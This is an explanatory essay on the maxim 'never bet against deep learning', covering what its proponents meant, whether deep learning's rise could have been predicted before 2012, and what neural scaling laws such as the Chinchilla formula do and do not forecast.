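# "Never bet against deep learning": was its success predictable, and does its record justify confidence?

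## What does "never bet against deep learning" mean, and who says it?

Deep learning is a way of making software in which a program learns a task from examples, whereas older methods had programmers write out the rules. It uses a neural network, which is a long calculation done in layers. "Deep" means that there are many layers. The input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces an answer, such as "cat". The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. To train the network, a program measures the error on an example, works out which way to move each weight to reduce the error, adjusts each one slightly in that direction, and repeats this over a very large number of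 examples.

Deep learning has repeatedly done things that critics said it could not do since 2012, when a deep neural network called AlexNet beat every rival program at recognising objects in photographs. It has also overtaken people on many tests. Some deep learning researchers draw from this history the maxim "never bet against deep learning". People who repeat it can mean quite different things, some much easier to prove wrong than others.

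### Scale, benchmarks and beating people

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Scaling means making the network larger and training it on more data with more compute, without changing the method. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, gave a small example in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from early 2020. His team trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. When they enlarged it from 500 internal units to 4,000, one unit began to track whether the reviewer was happy or unhappy with the product. The smaller network had shown no sign of this, though its training goal was the same. The team's theory was that a small network uses all its capacity on spelling and syntax, while a larger one, once it has modeled the syntax, can improve its predictions only by modeling some of the meaning.

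Researchers compare methods using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. ImageNet, the benchmark that made deep learning famous, is a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started in 2006. In its yearly competition, a program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It could make five guesses per photograph, and it scored an error if none matched the label.

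The usual figure for human error on this test, about 5%, is essentially one man's score. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015), he practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, using an interface that showed him the 1,000 categories with sample pictures. He got 5.1% wrong. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12% wrong. Early in 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by He and colleagues at Microsoft, reported a network with an error of 4.94%. The claim that computers passed people at image recognition in 2015 is based on that result.

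The result didn't mean that the network could see better than people, as He and colleagues themselves pointed out. Their network still failed on some pictures that any person would find trivial. The 1,000 categories include 120 breeds of dog, and people who confuse two terriers do so because they don't know the breeds. Some human errors came from an annotator overlooking that the right category existed. The network had trained on more than a million labelled photographs from these categories. The test also requires just one label per picture, which leaves out most of what people do with their eyes.

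*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) raises a more general worry about high scores. In "shortcut learning", a network picks up statistical associations in its training data that give correct answers for the wrong reasons, and then makes unpredictable errors when the inputs differ from that data. Sutskever, though more optimistic, made a similar point in 2020 when he said that a network solves its training problem in the easiest way available, so a task that doesn't require reasoning won't produce any. It is therefore safest to read "exceeds human performance" as meaning only that a system outscored particular people, working under particular conditions, on a particular benchmark.

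### The wordings

In the 2020 interview, Fridman asked whether neural networks could learn to find small computer programs that account for data. Sutskever said nobody had done it yet, but it should be possible in principle. When Fridman asked why, he replied that "it's unwise to bet against deep learning", and added that once people seem able to perform a cognitive function, it doesn't take too long before a deep network can too. He gave no other support for his answer, and none specific to program search. He later used the maxim again about self-driving cars, this time saying that the date was unknown.

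The best-known version comes from MIT Technology Review's October 2023 interview *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears*. Sutskever recalled that in OpenAI's first years he wasn't sure how progress would continue, but he held one explicit belief, that "one doesn't bet against deep learning." He said that whenever researchers run into an obstacle, they find a way around it within six months or a year. He didn't list the obstacles or say when they were overcome, so readers can't check that figure from the interview.

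Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever and shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made the claim as a challenge. He was the guest on The Robot Brains Podcast's *Geoff Hinton on revolutionizing artificial intelligence... again* (2022) in June 2022, three months after the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) in Nautilus. According to TechLife's *Gary Marcus Publicly Yells That Hinton And Musk*, Hinton said that people who talk of a wall should list things deep learning can't do, and that five years later it would be possible to show that deep learning had done them. Marcus replied within days that he had written such a list with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Hinton's wording is probably the most useful, because it requires named tasks and a date for checking them, which would be June 2027 for a list written that month.

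Other prominent researchers have made similar statements, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton. LeCun told VentureBeat in 2022 that obstacles were falling faster and faster. Communications of the ACM reported that he and Bengio saw no reason why deep learning systems could not be made to reason.

### Four claims under one slogan

According to TechLife, Marcus pointed out in June 2022 that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 confused a red cube on top of a blue cube with a blue cube on top of a red one. The task is to draw a scene exactly as a sentence describes it. What might someone have meant that month by telling him not to bet against deep learning?

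Perhaps the slogan means only that some deep network will manage the task some day. Making this eventual claim carries little risk, because long stagnation would make it less likely but could never refute it. If networks still get the cubes wrong in 2030, a later one could get them right. Only a proof that no trainable network could do the task would refute the claim, and it's hard to see how anyone would prove that about an ordinary human skill.

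The dated claim adds a deadline, such as Hinton's five years, and it fails if the deadline passes with the task undone. This only works if both sides agree beforehand on what counts as done. If a program gets the cubes right once in ten tries, people can disagree about whether it can draw them, so someone has to fix the number of prompts, the pass mark and the judge. Sutskever applied his "six months or a year" to obstacles rather than to a whole task, and researchers might clear a technical obstacle in months but still need a decade to finish the task. He has been cautious about long-range dates. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Ilya Sutskever* when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do any task a person can) would arrive, he hesitated to give a number and said that optimistic people who work on the technology tend to underestimate the time.

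The universal claim is that no intellectual task is beyond deep learning. A November 2020 interview with Hinton, which Slashdot reposted, had a headline to the effect that deep learning is going to be able to do everything. Sutskever argued for the claim in MIT Technology Review by comparing artificial networks to the brain. Both take in signals, combine them and use some simple rule to determine whether to pass the result on. If the likeness holds, a big enough artificial network should be able to do something similar to whatever a human brain can do.

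The interviewer calls the comparison a massive simplification. Even if it holds, it would show only that some setting of the weights does what a brain does, not that training can find that setting. Sutskever recognizes this difference in other contexts. In the 2020 interview, he called trainability the one thing the field cannot give up, and said that a solution nobody can reach by training is useless, however good it would be.

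A single task that deep learning can never do would refute the universal claim, and taken literally the claim is already false. Sutskever himself mentioned a counterexample. Finding the shortest program that generates a given set of data is not computable, so no finite amount of compute is enough to do it in general. People can't do that either, so the version worth defending is the one he gave in 2020, which covers only what people can do. That version combines many separate claims, each saying that deep learning will eventually do a particular task. It is false if any one of them is false, but showing that deep learning will never do a particular task is as hard as before.

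The scale-only claim is that more compute and data will be enough, without new ideas. Evidence against it would be an error rate that stops falling while compute and data keep growing, or a task that is solved only after somebody changes the method. Critics attack this reading of the maxim most often, but Sutskever doesn't seem to hold it. In his 2023 version, researchers find ways around obstacles, which sounds like it involves new ideas. In Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), he credited scaling with much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models, and expected things to change somewhat after that. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the years from 2026 as another age of research.

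That puts him closer to Marcus than the slogans suggest. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus says that AGI needs a paradigm shift and that language models alone look increasingly unlikely to be the answer, but he doesn't say that AGI is impossible. Part of their remaining disagreement is about what would count as deep learning after such a shift.

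The boundary of what counts as deep learning is blurry. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) asks how much further deep learning can go through more compute, better data, engineering tricks and "patching in other software tools". It would be odd to credit deep learning alone with a success that depended on those other tools. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker contrasts scaling up with adding different mechanisms, such as a knowledge database and propositional reasoning. If any program that contains a neural network counts as deep learning, a bet on deep learning becomes very hard to lose.

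A stricter test is whether the ability comes from training a many-layered network by gradually adjusting its weights. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's current chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls results from mid-2023 that gave his team confidence that they could scale up the training of reasoning models, in which a model that has already learned from text goes on to form its own chains of thought. This training still adjusts the weights, so it is deep learning, but it was also a new step in the method. What such models achieve therefore supports the eventual claim but does little to support the scale-only one.

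In June 2022, someone could have been sure that a deep network would eventually draw the cubes correctly but doubted that it would happen within two years. She could also have expected it to require a better way of linking words to parts of the picture, and believed that no deep network would ever run an unfamiliar kitchen as a competent cook would. She would then accept the eventual claim for this task and reject the other three readings, without contradiction. Her neighbour might have expected correct cubes within a year, from a bigger model alone, and had no opinion about kitchens. If a model with a new design had then drawn the cubes correctly after eighteen months, she would have been right to expect a new method, and her neighbour would have been right to expect success within two years.

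### Advice, and the price of a bet

People use the maxim as advice about what to work on as well as a forecast, and the advice can be good even when the forecast is doubtful. A researcher can sensibly pick an approach that will probably fail if success would be very valuable and few others are trying. In the 2020 interview, Sutskever said that deep learning's breakthrough needed data, compute and people with the conviction that existing ideas would work at a size nobody had tried. He thought it had been "pretty rational" to pass over neural networks, since they had not been the best method for much of anything.

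The same reasoning can count against the maxim once the field is popular. Even if deep learning is the most likely route to some result, one more person working on it may add very little (Sutskever noted that the number of researchers makes life harder for individuals), and a neglected alternative with a small chance of working could be a better use of a career. Hinton gave the opposite advice, according to TechLife, which reports that he called any investment in symbol processing, the older approach in which programs manipulate explicit symbols by rules, a huge mistake. If enough people follow advice like that, the alternatives get little money and talent, so their poor results are weak evidence about what they could have done.

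"Never bet against" also leaves out the odds, so no one can use it to decide whether to take a particular bet. Someone who thinks deep learning is 90% likely to do a task by the deadline should still bet against it if that bet pays twenty to one. The maxim doesn't indicate whether its author thinks success is 60% or 99% likely.

Marcus proposed something more definite in the weeks around Hinton's challenge. Elon Musk had said that he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered him a bet on it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI*. According to TechLife, the stake was $100,000, and Musk would win if AI could do at least three of five things in 2029: follow a film and explain what is happening in it, do the same for a novel, work as a competent cook in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of error-free code from a description in ordinary language,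 and turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Offers from other people raised the pot to $500,000. Musk had not answered when TechLife published its article. At equal stakes, and leaving aside any taste for gambling, accepting would have implied that he thought he had a better than even chance of winning.

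## Could the success of deep learning have been predicted before 2012?

Some people predicted the rise of learning machines before 2012, and a few staked their careers on neural networks in particular. But among enough forecasters somebody will be right by luck, so their success alone doesn't show that deep learning's success was predictable. That also depends on whether anybody had a method that would have led to the right answer, and whether the evidence of the time justified confidence in it. Forecasters had such a method for computer hardware, but they had almost none for neural networks until about 2010, and what they had covered only narrow tasks.

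### Moravec's estimate

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early numerical forecast. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated how much computing power, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), a machine would need to do a brain's work, and when that power would be cheap.

He began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand its job well and robot vision programs do something similar. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

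1,000,000 points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If brain tissue does about the same amount of work per cubic centimetre everywhere, matching the whole brain takes

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

In 1998 an individual AI program typically ran at about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS required a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, computers would have reached 100 million MIPS in 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively. Moravec based his own estimate on a chart of the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900, and expected home computers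 to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

The weak step is the one from the retina to the brain, which *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, a later statement of the estimate, calls "a risky extrapolation". Moravec offered the chess computer Deep Blue as a check. It beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a third of his brainpower would have sounded plausible too if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power.

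Because computing power grows exponentially, errors like this change the predicted date relatively little. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the mid-1980s he had scaled up from the retina by number of neurons instead of volume and got 10 trillion instructions per second, a tenth of his later figure. At one doubling every 18 months, a tenfold error moves the date by only five years.

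Changing the assumption about what has to be copied moves Moravec's date much further. Moravec assumed efficient programs that do the same job as a large group of neurons without imitating each cell. John Stevens considered simulating the cells themselves in a 1985 Byte magazine article, which is quoted in a Physics Forums thread that shares Moravec's title. He estimated that a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to simulate a hundredth of a second of one retinal nerve cell's activity. Simulating ten million cells in real time would therefore take more than ten billion times the computing power Moravec estimated for the retina, which would delay the date by about 50 years.

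Moravec's hardware forecast was very close for one made 24 years ahead. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 at $1,599, does about 83 trillion arithmetic operations per second, though these aren't quite the general-purpose instructions he counted, and ordinary processors at that price are far slower. He also expected manufacturers to train programs on central computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, then copy the results into each robot. Companies now make large models in much the same way, on bigger computers than he supposed. His forecast for abilities was looser. He thought machines would match people, even at hand-eye coordination and social interaction, by about the late 2040s.

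His earlier dates are less impressive, though he had made them conditional on large efforts that never happened. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s his estimate was 20 years, if AI got the kind of money that went to weapons laboratories.

Moravec's view that hardware was the bottleneck was unusual. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Many experienced researchers scoffed at Moravec's dates and suggested a few centuries instead. He replied that AI's poor record was weaker evidence against his dates than it seemed, because the power available to a single AI program had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computers in general had become 100,000 times more powerful over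 that period, but AI budgets had shrunk and researchers had bought cheaper machines.

That was a good argument, but it applied to every method that needed more computing power. Moravec had a way to predict when machines would be powerful enough, but it gave no reason to pick neural networks over other methods. He expected learning to matter more as programs grew, but one of his main examples was a speech recogniser built on statistical tables.

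### Perceptrons and the problem of training

In the 1960s the leading neural network was the perceptron, which in its simplest form has one layer of adjustable weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of it, *Perceptrons*, in 1969. The standard illustration of its limits is a task with two inputs, each on or off, in which the perceptron must answer yes when exactly one is on. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total is above a threshold.

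With both inputs off, the total is zero and the answer must be no, so the threshold cannot be below zero. Each weight must be above the threshold, since either input alone should produce a yes. But then the sum of the two weights is also above the threshold, so any weights that get the other three cases right make the perceptron wrongly answer yes when both inputs are on.

A second layer removes the problem, but in 1969 researchers had no established way to train one. Minsky and Papert guessed that extending the network to more layers would prove sterile. The method that eventually worked, backpropagation, calculates how each weight in every layer contributes to the error. It became widely known in 1986. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias cited this 17-year gap as a measure of how slowly such ideas arrive. Minsky was still doubtful around 1990. In his essay *Logical vs. Analogical*,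 he called purely numerical networks "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well", and found purely symbolic systems deficient in other ways.

Backpropagation didn't make deep networks work straight away either. In a 2015 podcast, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, Sutskever recalled that in the early 2000s researchers widely believed that nobody could train a network with ten hidden layers. People who tried got no sensible results, which supported this belief.

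Training starts from random weights, and the cause turned out to be simply that researchers had been making them too small. If each layer halves the strength of the signal, less than a thousandth remains after ten layers. Changes in the input then barely affect the output, so the training procedure has nothing to improve. With larger starting weights, the signal gets through and the same procedure works. Even in 2015, Sutskever said no theorem explained why the procedure should work, and called it "a very fortunate situation".

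### The argument from slow neurons

Sutskever also gave a reason to expect networks of moderate depth to be enough. In an interview with David Beyer for O'Reilly, he noted that people recognise objects in a fraction of a second although their neurons are slow. If a neuron takes about 10 milliseconds to respond and recognition takes 150, there is time for only about 15 steps in a row, though many neurons can work at once during each step. An artificial network does one such step per layer, so one with 10 or 15 layers should be able to recognise objects too.

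He said that this belief motivated his work on AlexNet with Alex Krizhevsky. He was looking back after AlexNet had succeeded, so hindsight may have shaped his account, but the argument was certainly available earlier. Sutskever remembered a paper on it from the early 1980s, probably the one in which Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that the brain does complicated things in fewer than a hundred steps.

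So for thirty years, people had a respectable reason to think that some network of modest depth could recognise objects. It persuaded few of them because, like Sutskever's comparison of networks to the brain, it leaves open whether training can find the right weights, and for much of that time the experiments suggested that it couldn't. Sutskever called the existence of a good solution the primary question and said that if one exists, the rest is a matter of getting data and training, but that part was still failing in 2005.

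The argument also covers only what people do quickly, such as recognising a face or a spoken word. Someone who works on a proof for an hour has time for 360,000 steps of 10 milliseconds, and nothing in the argument suggests that 15 layers could do the same. A network could perform more steps if it were run many times with its results fed back in, and Sutskever was already interested in models that could do more steps in sequence. But training would then have to produce a long chain of useful steps, most of which no one has labelled as right or wrong.

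Networks like AlexNet learn from labelled examples, whereas unsupervised learning uses data without labels, such as ordinary text. In 2015, Sutskever told Beyer that he couldn't even articulate what researchers wanted from unsupervised learning, and that it had not yet made a profound difference in any important application. OpenAI later trained GPT-3 mainly by having it predict the next piece of text, which needs no human labels. So one of the field's most confident and best-informed people had no worked-out account of the method behind its next great success. His general forecasts still did well. He told Simonite, in *Ilya Sutskever, 29*, that deep learning should beat existing translation technology by a good margin, and Google began moving its translation service to neural networks the following year.

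### What Ng had seen, and Bengio's advice

A few insiders had experimental results to support their confidence in deep learning. Andrew Ng, who ran a machine learning group at Stanford, recalls in his letter *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past* that small experiments there convinced him that making neural networks bigger would bring large gains. In 2010, he presented a graph by Adam Coates and Honglak Lee at a meeting. It showed that, for a range of models, accuracy improved with the number of features, the patterns that a model learns to detect in its input. Ng says that if he had to pick one reason he pushed to start Google Brain, Google's deep learning team, it would be this graph.

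Before 2012, researchers could have made some predictions by measuring how performance changed with size on models small enough to train and then extrapolating, though this method had limits. The graph appears to match one that Coates, Lee and Ng published in 2011, in a study of networks with a single layer of learned features. If so, it supported making networks larger but provided little evidence about making them deeper. It also covered a limited range of sizes, and the curve could have flattened just beyond that range.

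Ng says that around 2008 Yoshua Bengio, who already believed in neural networks, advised him to work on inventing algorithms rather than bet on scaling. Ng tells the story as one of rightly ignoring doubters, and he was right about scaling. But Bengio's advice was reasonable, because deep networks were hard to train at the time and a bigger network is no use if it doesn't train. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Bengio published one of the best-known rules for choosing the size of the starting weights, the problem that Sutskever later described. Deep learning's success required both larger networks and better ways to train them, so Ng and Bengio were each working on part of what was missing.

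### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered their network, AlexNet, in the 2012 ImageNet competition. It had about 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers. The first five layers were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small set of weights to every patch of the picture, so the network didn't have to learn what an edge looks like in each corner. Krizhevsky had written very fast code to run such layers on graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once. Training on 1.2 million labelled photographs took two of these chips five to six days.

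AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several networks, some of which had been trained on extra images, but even without those images the team had an error rate of 16.4%.

The competition's earlier results wouldn't have prepared anybody for this. The winners had error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and continuing that trend would have given about 23% in 2012. The best 2012 entry without a deep network did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. Extrapolating from a benchmark works while people keep improving the same kind of program, but the 2012 improvement came from a kind that hadn't been winning.

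The parts of AlexNet were mostly old. Backpropagation and convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, but researchers now had cheap graphics chips, a very large set of labelled pictures and several improvements in training, all at the same time. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI concluded from this that the conventional wisdom had been right, because the components didn't work until somebody combined them. Another reader, with more than 30 years in symbolic AI, admitted that he had never thought neural networks could do more than recognise characters. *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, a post signed "Andrej", asks what could have brought AlexNet ten years earlier and finds it hard to name any single thing.

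### A trap, or a reasonable mistake?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, thinks that researchers were caught in a trap, and that the generality of neural networks was what set it. When computers are weak and data is scarce, a researcher can always do better by building in some knowledge of the problem. A person who writes a program to read printed letters can tell it to look for loops and straight strokes. A general network has to discover loops and strokes from examples, and with few examples it does so badly. So the general method loses the early comparisons, even if it would win with a thousand times the compute. (Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" covers the other side of this, the tendency of general methods to win once compute is plentiful.)

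When the general method loses, money and talent go to the winners, so few people run the many failed trials that would show how to make it work, and its record stays poor. Its supporters can say that it will work on future computers, but to everyone else that sounds like wishful thinking. This changes only when computing becomes so cheap that a researcher with almost no funding can afford those trials. By then, far more computing power is available than the method needs for its first successes, so they come suddenly. Gwern thinks that if researchers had known the right techniques from the start, they would have seen gradual improvement from the 1980s on.

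This explanation fits AlexNet well, which is unsurprising because it was written after the event. But a bad method with loyal supporters would also have lost the early comparisons and received little money, and its supporters would also have asked for bigger computers. Someone in 1995 who accepted Gwern's whole account of how good methods get neglected would still not have known whether neural networks were one of them. Gwern half concedes this when he asks which graph he should have believed, and can't remember any performance graphs for neural networks. Ng had one by 2010, too late to help anyone deciding in 1995.

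Gwern goes further and argues that deep learning could not have won in the 1970s in any alternate history, because having the ideas earlier would have made little difference without the compute. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy* questions this. He points out that famous networks from around 1990 were small, including one that read handwritten digits and one that played backgammon. He asks whether a network with about 20,000 weights would really have been too expensive in the 1960s if anyone had known backpropagation.

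A rough calculation supports him. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each example, so a network with 20,000 weights needs 120,000 operations per example. Showing it 10,000 examples 20 times each takes 24 billion operations. A well-equipped laboratory could have done this in about seven hours at a million operations per second, or perhaps in several days on a machine that needed many instructions for each multiplication.

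Training AlexNet, by contrast, would have taken the same machine nearly 14,000 years, at roughly 4 billion operations per picture and 90 passes through 1.2 million pictures. Better ideas might therefore have produced the digit readers of 1990 a decade or two earlier, and those might have attracted money and students, but better ideas couldn't have brought AlexNet forward by nearly as much. Gwern seems to be right about the large successes but too sweeping about the small ones.

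In the 1980s and 1990s, a researcher choosing the best tool for a task was usually prudent to neglect neural networks. Other methods often worked better, and researchers couldn't get the deeper networks to train. Sutskever himself has called passing them over fairly rational. It was also reasonable to think a breakthrough within five years was unlikely.

It was less reasonable to conclude that the approach could never work. Experiments on machines with the power of an insect's nervous system, to use Moravec's comparison, are weak evidence about machines a million times faster. A few small groups cost little, so a funding body could sensibly have supported them even if their chance of success was only 5%.

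### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, is a well-documented example of someone who didn't predict deep learning's success. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, which MinibearRex (2012) dates to 17 November 2008, he objected to people who presented neural networks as a revolutionary alternative to logic. ("Connectionist" is an older word for approaches based on neural networks.) He noted that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years, but added that this alone didn't justify any particular conclusion. Around the same time, he argued that a network doesn't become intelligent merely because it shares a feature with the brain, such as having many simple units that work in parallel. In a comment, he described himself as no fan of neurons.

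In 2023, on Lex Fridman's podcast, he agreed that his intuition about neural networks had been wrong. In a TED talk that year, he guessed that AI smarter than humanity would take zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

People still argue about how large his mistake was. His defenders say he never denied that neural networks could work. They say his main objection was that nobody could see how the networks reached their answers, which would make powerful ones dangerous. On this view, he was wrong only about the timing. His critics reply that someone who expected neural networks to succeed wouldn't have written about them in that tone. Both can be right, since he could have accepted that neural networks would eventually succeed and still have been badly wrong about when.

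He was right that sharing a feature with the brain doesn't guarantee intelligence, and Gwern makes a similar point when he notes that planes don't flap their wings. But refuting a bad argument for neural networks gave him no evidence against them. His view of them should have been the same as before he heard the argument, yet he seems to have become more doubtful.

### Confident programmes that didn't work out

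Conviction was common in AI and often went with approaches that disappointed, though the people now famous for it are those who backed neural networks through the lean years. According to Moravec, the pioneers of the 1950s expected that computers with the right programs would surpass people at higher mental work as thoroughly as they had at arithmetic, and a large project set out to translate Russian scientific literature automatically. By 1960 the first results had dampened both hopes. McCarthy waited for breakthroughs in theory. In the 1980s companies sold expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, but these systems never developed into general intelligence.

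Neural network researchers had disappointments too. When Sutskever started his doctorate, training a network one layer at a time was extremely popular, but AlexNet didn't use this method. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was right early on to expect rapid progress, but he based this expectation partly on hardware trends and partly on discoveries about the brain that have since had little influence on the leading systems.

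No one seems to have made a full list of programmes whose leaders were confident of success, so the success rate of such programmes is unknown. Even if one in ten succeeded, an outsider who knew only that a programme's leaders were confident should have given it about a 10% chance. To justify a much higher estimate, the outsider would have needed evidence that the failed programmes had lacked.

Ng's graph was evidence of that kind, but computer chess had a steadily rising curve too. Over forty years chess programs went from atrocious play to beating the world champion, largely because they could examine ten million times as many sequences of moves. Many early researchers believed that mastering chess would reveal the core of human intellect, according to a history of the field by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, quoted in Open Philanthropy's (2016) review of past AI forecasts. Extrapolating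 the curve correctly predicted better chess, but Deep Blue, the program that beat the champion, could do nothing else. Likewise, a careful reader of Ng's graph in 2010 could have expected larger networks to get better at recognising pictures, but the graph gave no reason to expect them to write essays.

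## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave open?

Researchers have since replaced graphs like Ng's with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a network's error to its size, training data and compute. With a good scaling law, a company can forecast a large model's error from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, before it pays for the large training run. It is much harder to forecast whether the large model will be able to add up a bill or draw a red cube on top of a blue one, and researchers still disagree about how far anyone can predict such abilities.

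### From graphs to formulas

In an early broad study, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error fell in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition as networks and training sets grew. They found power laws, in which multiplying the data by ten always cuts the error by the same fraction. If the first tenfold increase takes the error from 20% to 16%, the next takes it to 12.8%. Existing theory couldn't explain the slopes of the curves.

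Later work concentrated on language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) by giving a probability to every possible token. A model's loss on a token is ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/7 would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss follows precise power laws in network size, amount of data and compute.

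Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger network and more text. Kaplan's team advised putting most of any increase in compute into size, so that a laboratory with ten times the compute would train a network 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for the same tenfold increase.

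The disagreement came partly from how Kaplan's team measured shorter runs. A training program usually makes large adjustments to the weights at first and much smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan's team planned every run for the same length and, for shorter runs, used losses from partway through, before the small final adjustments. Those losses were worse than if the run had been planned to stop at that point. Kaplan's team also used much smaller networks, many with fewer than 100 million weights, and Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the trend bends slightly as networks grow.

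They then tested their advice by training a large model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher, an existing model from their company, DeepMind. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tests, as they had predicted. Laboratories had been following the earlier advice for two years, so an error in a fitted formula had led them to use a lot of compute inefficiently.

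### The 2022 formula with numbers in it

Hoffmann's team summarised its results in the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since even a perfect predictor can't know which word a writer will choose next. A/N^a is the extra loss because the network has a limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss because it has trained on a limited amount of text. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, while a and b set how quickly they shrink.

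The team's fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the formula gives

1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

Gopher's numbers give about 1.99, so the formula agrees that Chinchilla was the better use of the compute. With ten times Chinchilla's weights and ten times its tokens, the result is

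1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81.

Using a hundred times the compute halves the part of the loss that training can remove. The typical probability the model assigns to the right token then rises from about one in seven to about one in six. Whether that improvement is large or small depends on what it enables the model to do, which the scaling-law formula does not predict.

The constants published by Hoffmann's team needed correcting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered about 240 of the original data points by reading positions and colours off a published chart, then refitted the formula. The original constants fitted these points poorly, partly because of rounding. The original paper gave b as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, and this difference inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The fitting program had also stopped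 too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed, which made the constants look far more certain than they were. Error margins as narrow as those published would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500.

With the new constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, before rounding), the forecasts for the two example models are about 1.97 and 1.89. The difference from the old forecast is small for the first model and about twice as large for the second. Under the new constants, no model of any size could reach the old forecast of 1.81, because the floor E is slightly higher than that.

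A formula can also fit the runs it was based on and still extrapolate badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this on Hoffmann's original data. The formula fit the whole set well, but when the researchers fitted it only to runs that used less compute, it predicted the runs that used more compute poorly. The largest of those took 50 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, and the forecasts got worse as that gap widened. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ from one experimental setting to another.

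The best-known advice from the 2022 work is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio minimises the loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use may therefore train a smaller model on far more text.

### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

A scaling law for loss doesn't imply that larger models will be able to reason or do arithmetic. Predicting that requires a further assumption, called the scaling hypothesis, that networks will acquire more and more general abilities as they grow and predict their data better, without major new ideas. Its strongest form is the scale-only claim. The argument for the hypothesis is a broader version of the theory that Sutskever's team drew from the Amazon reviews.

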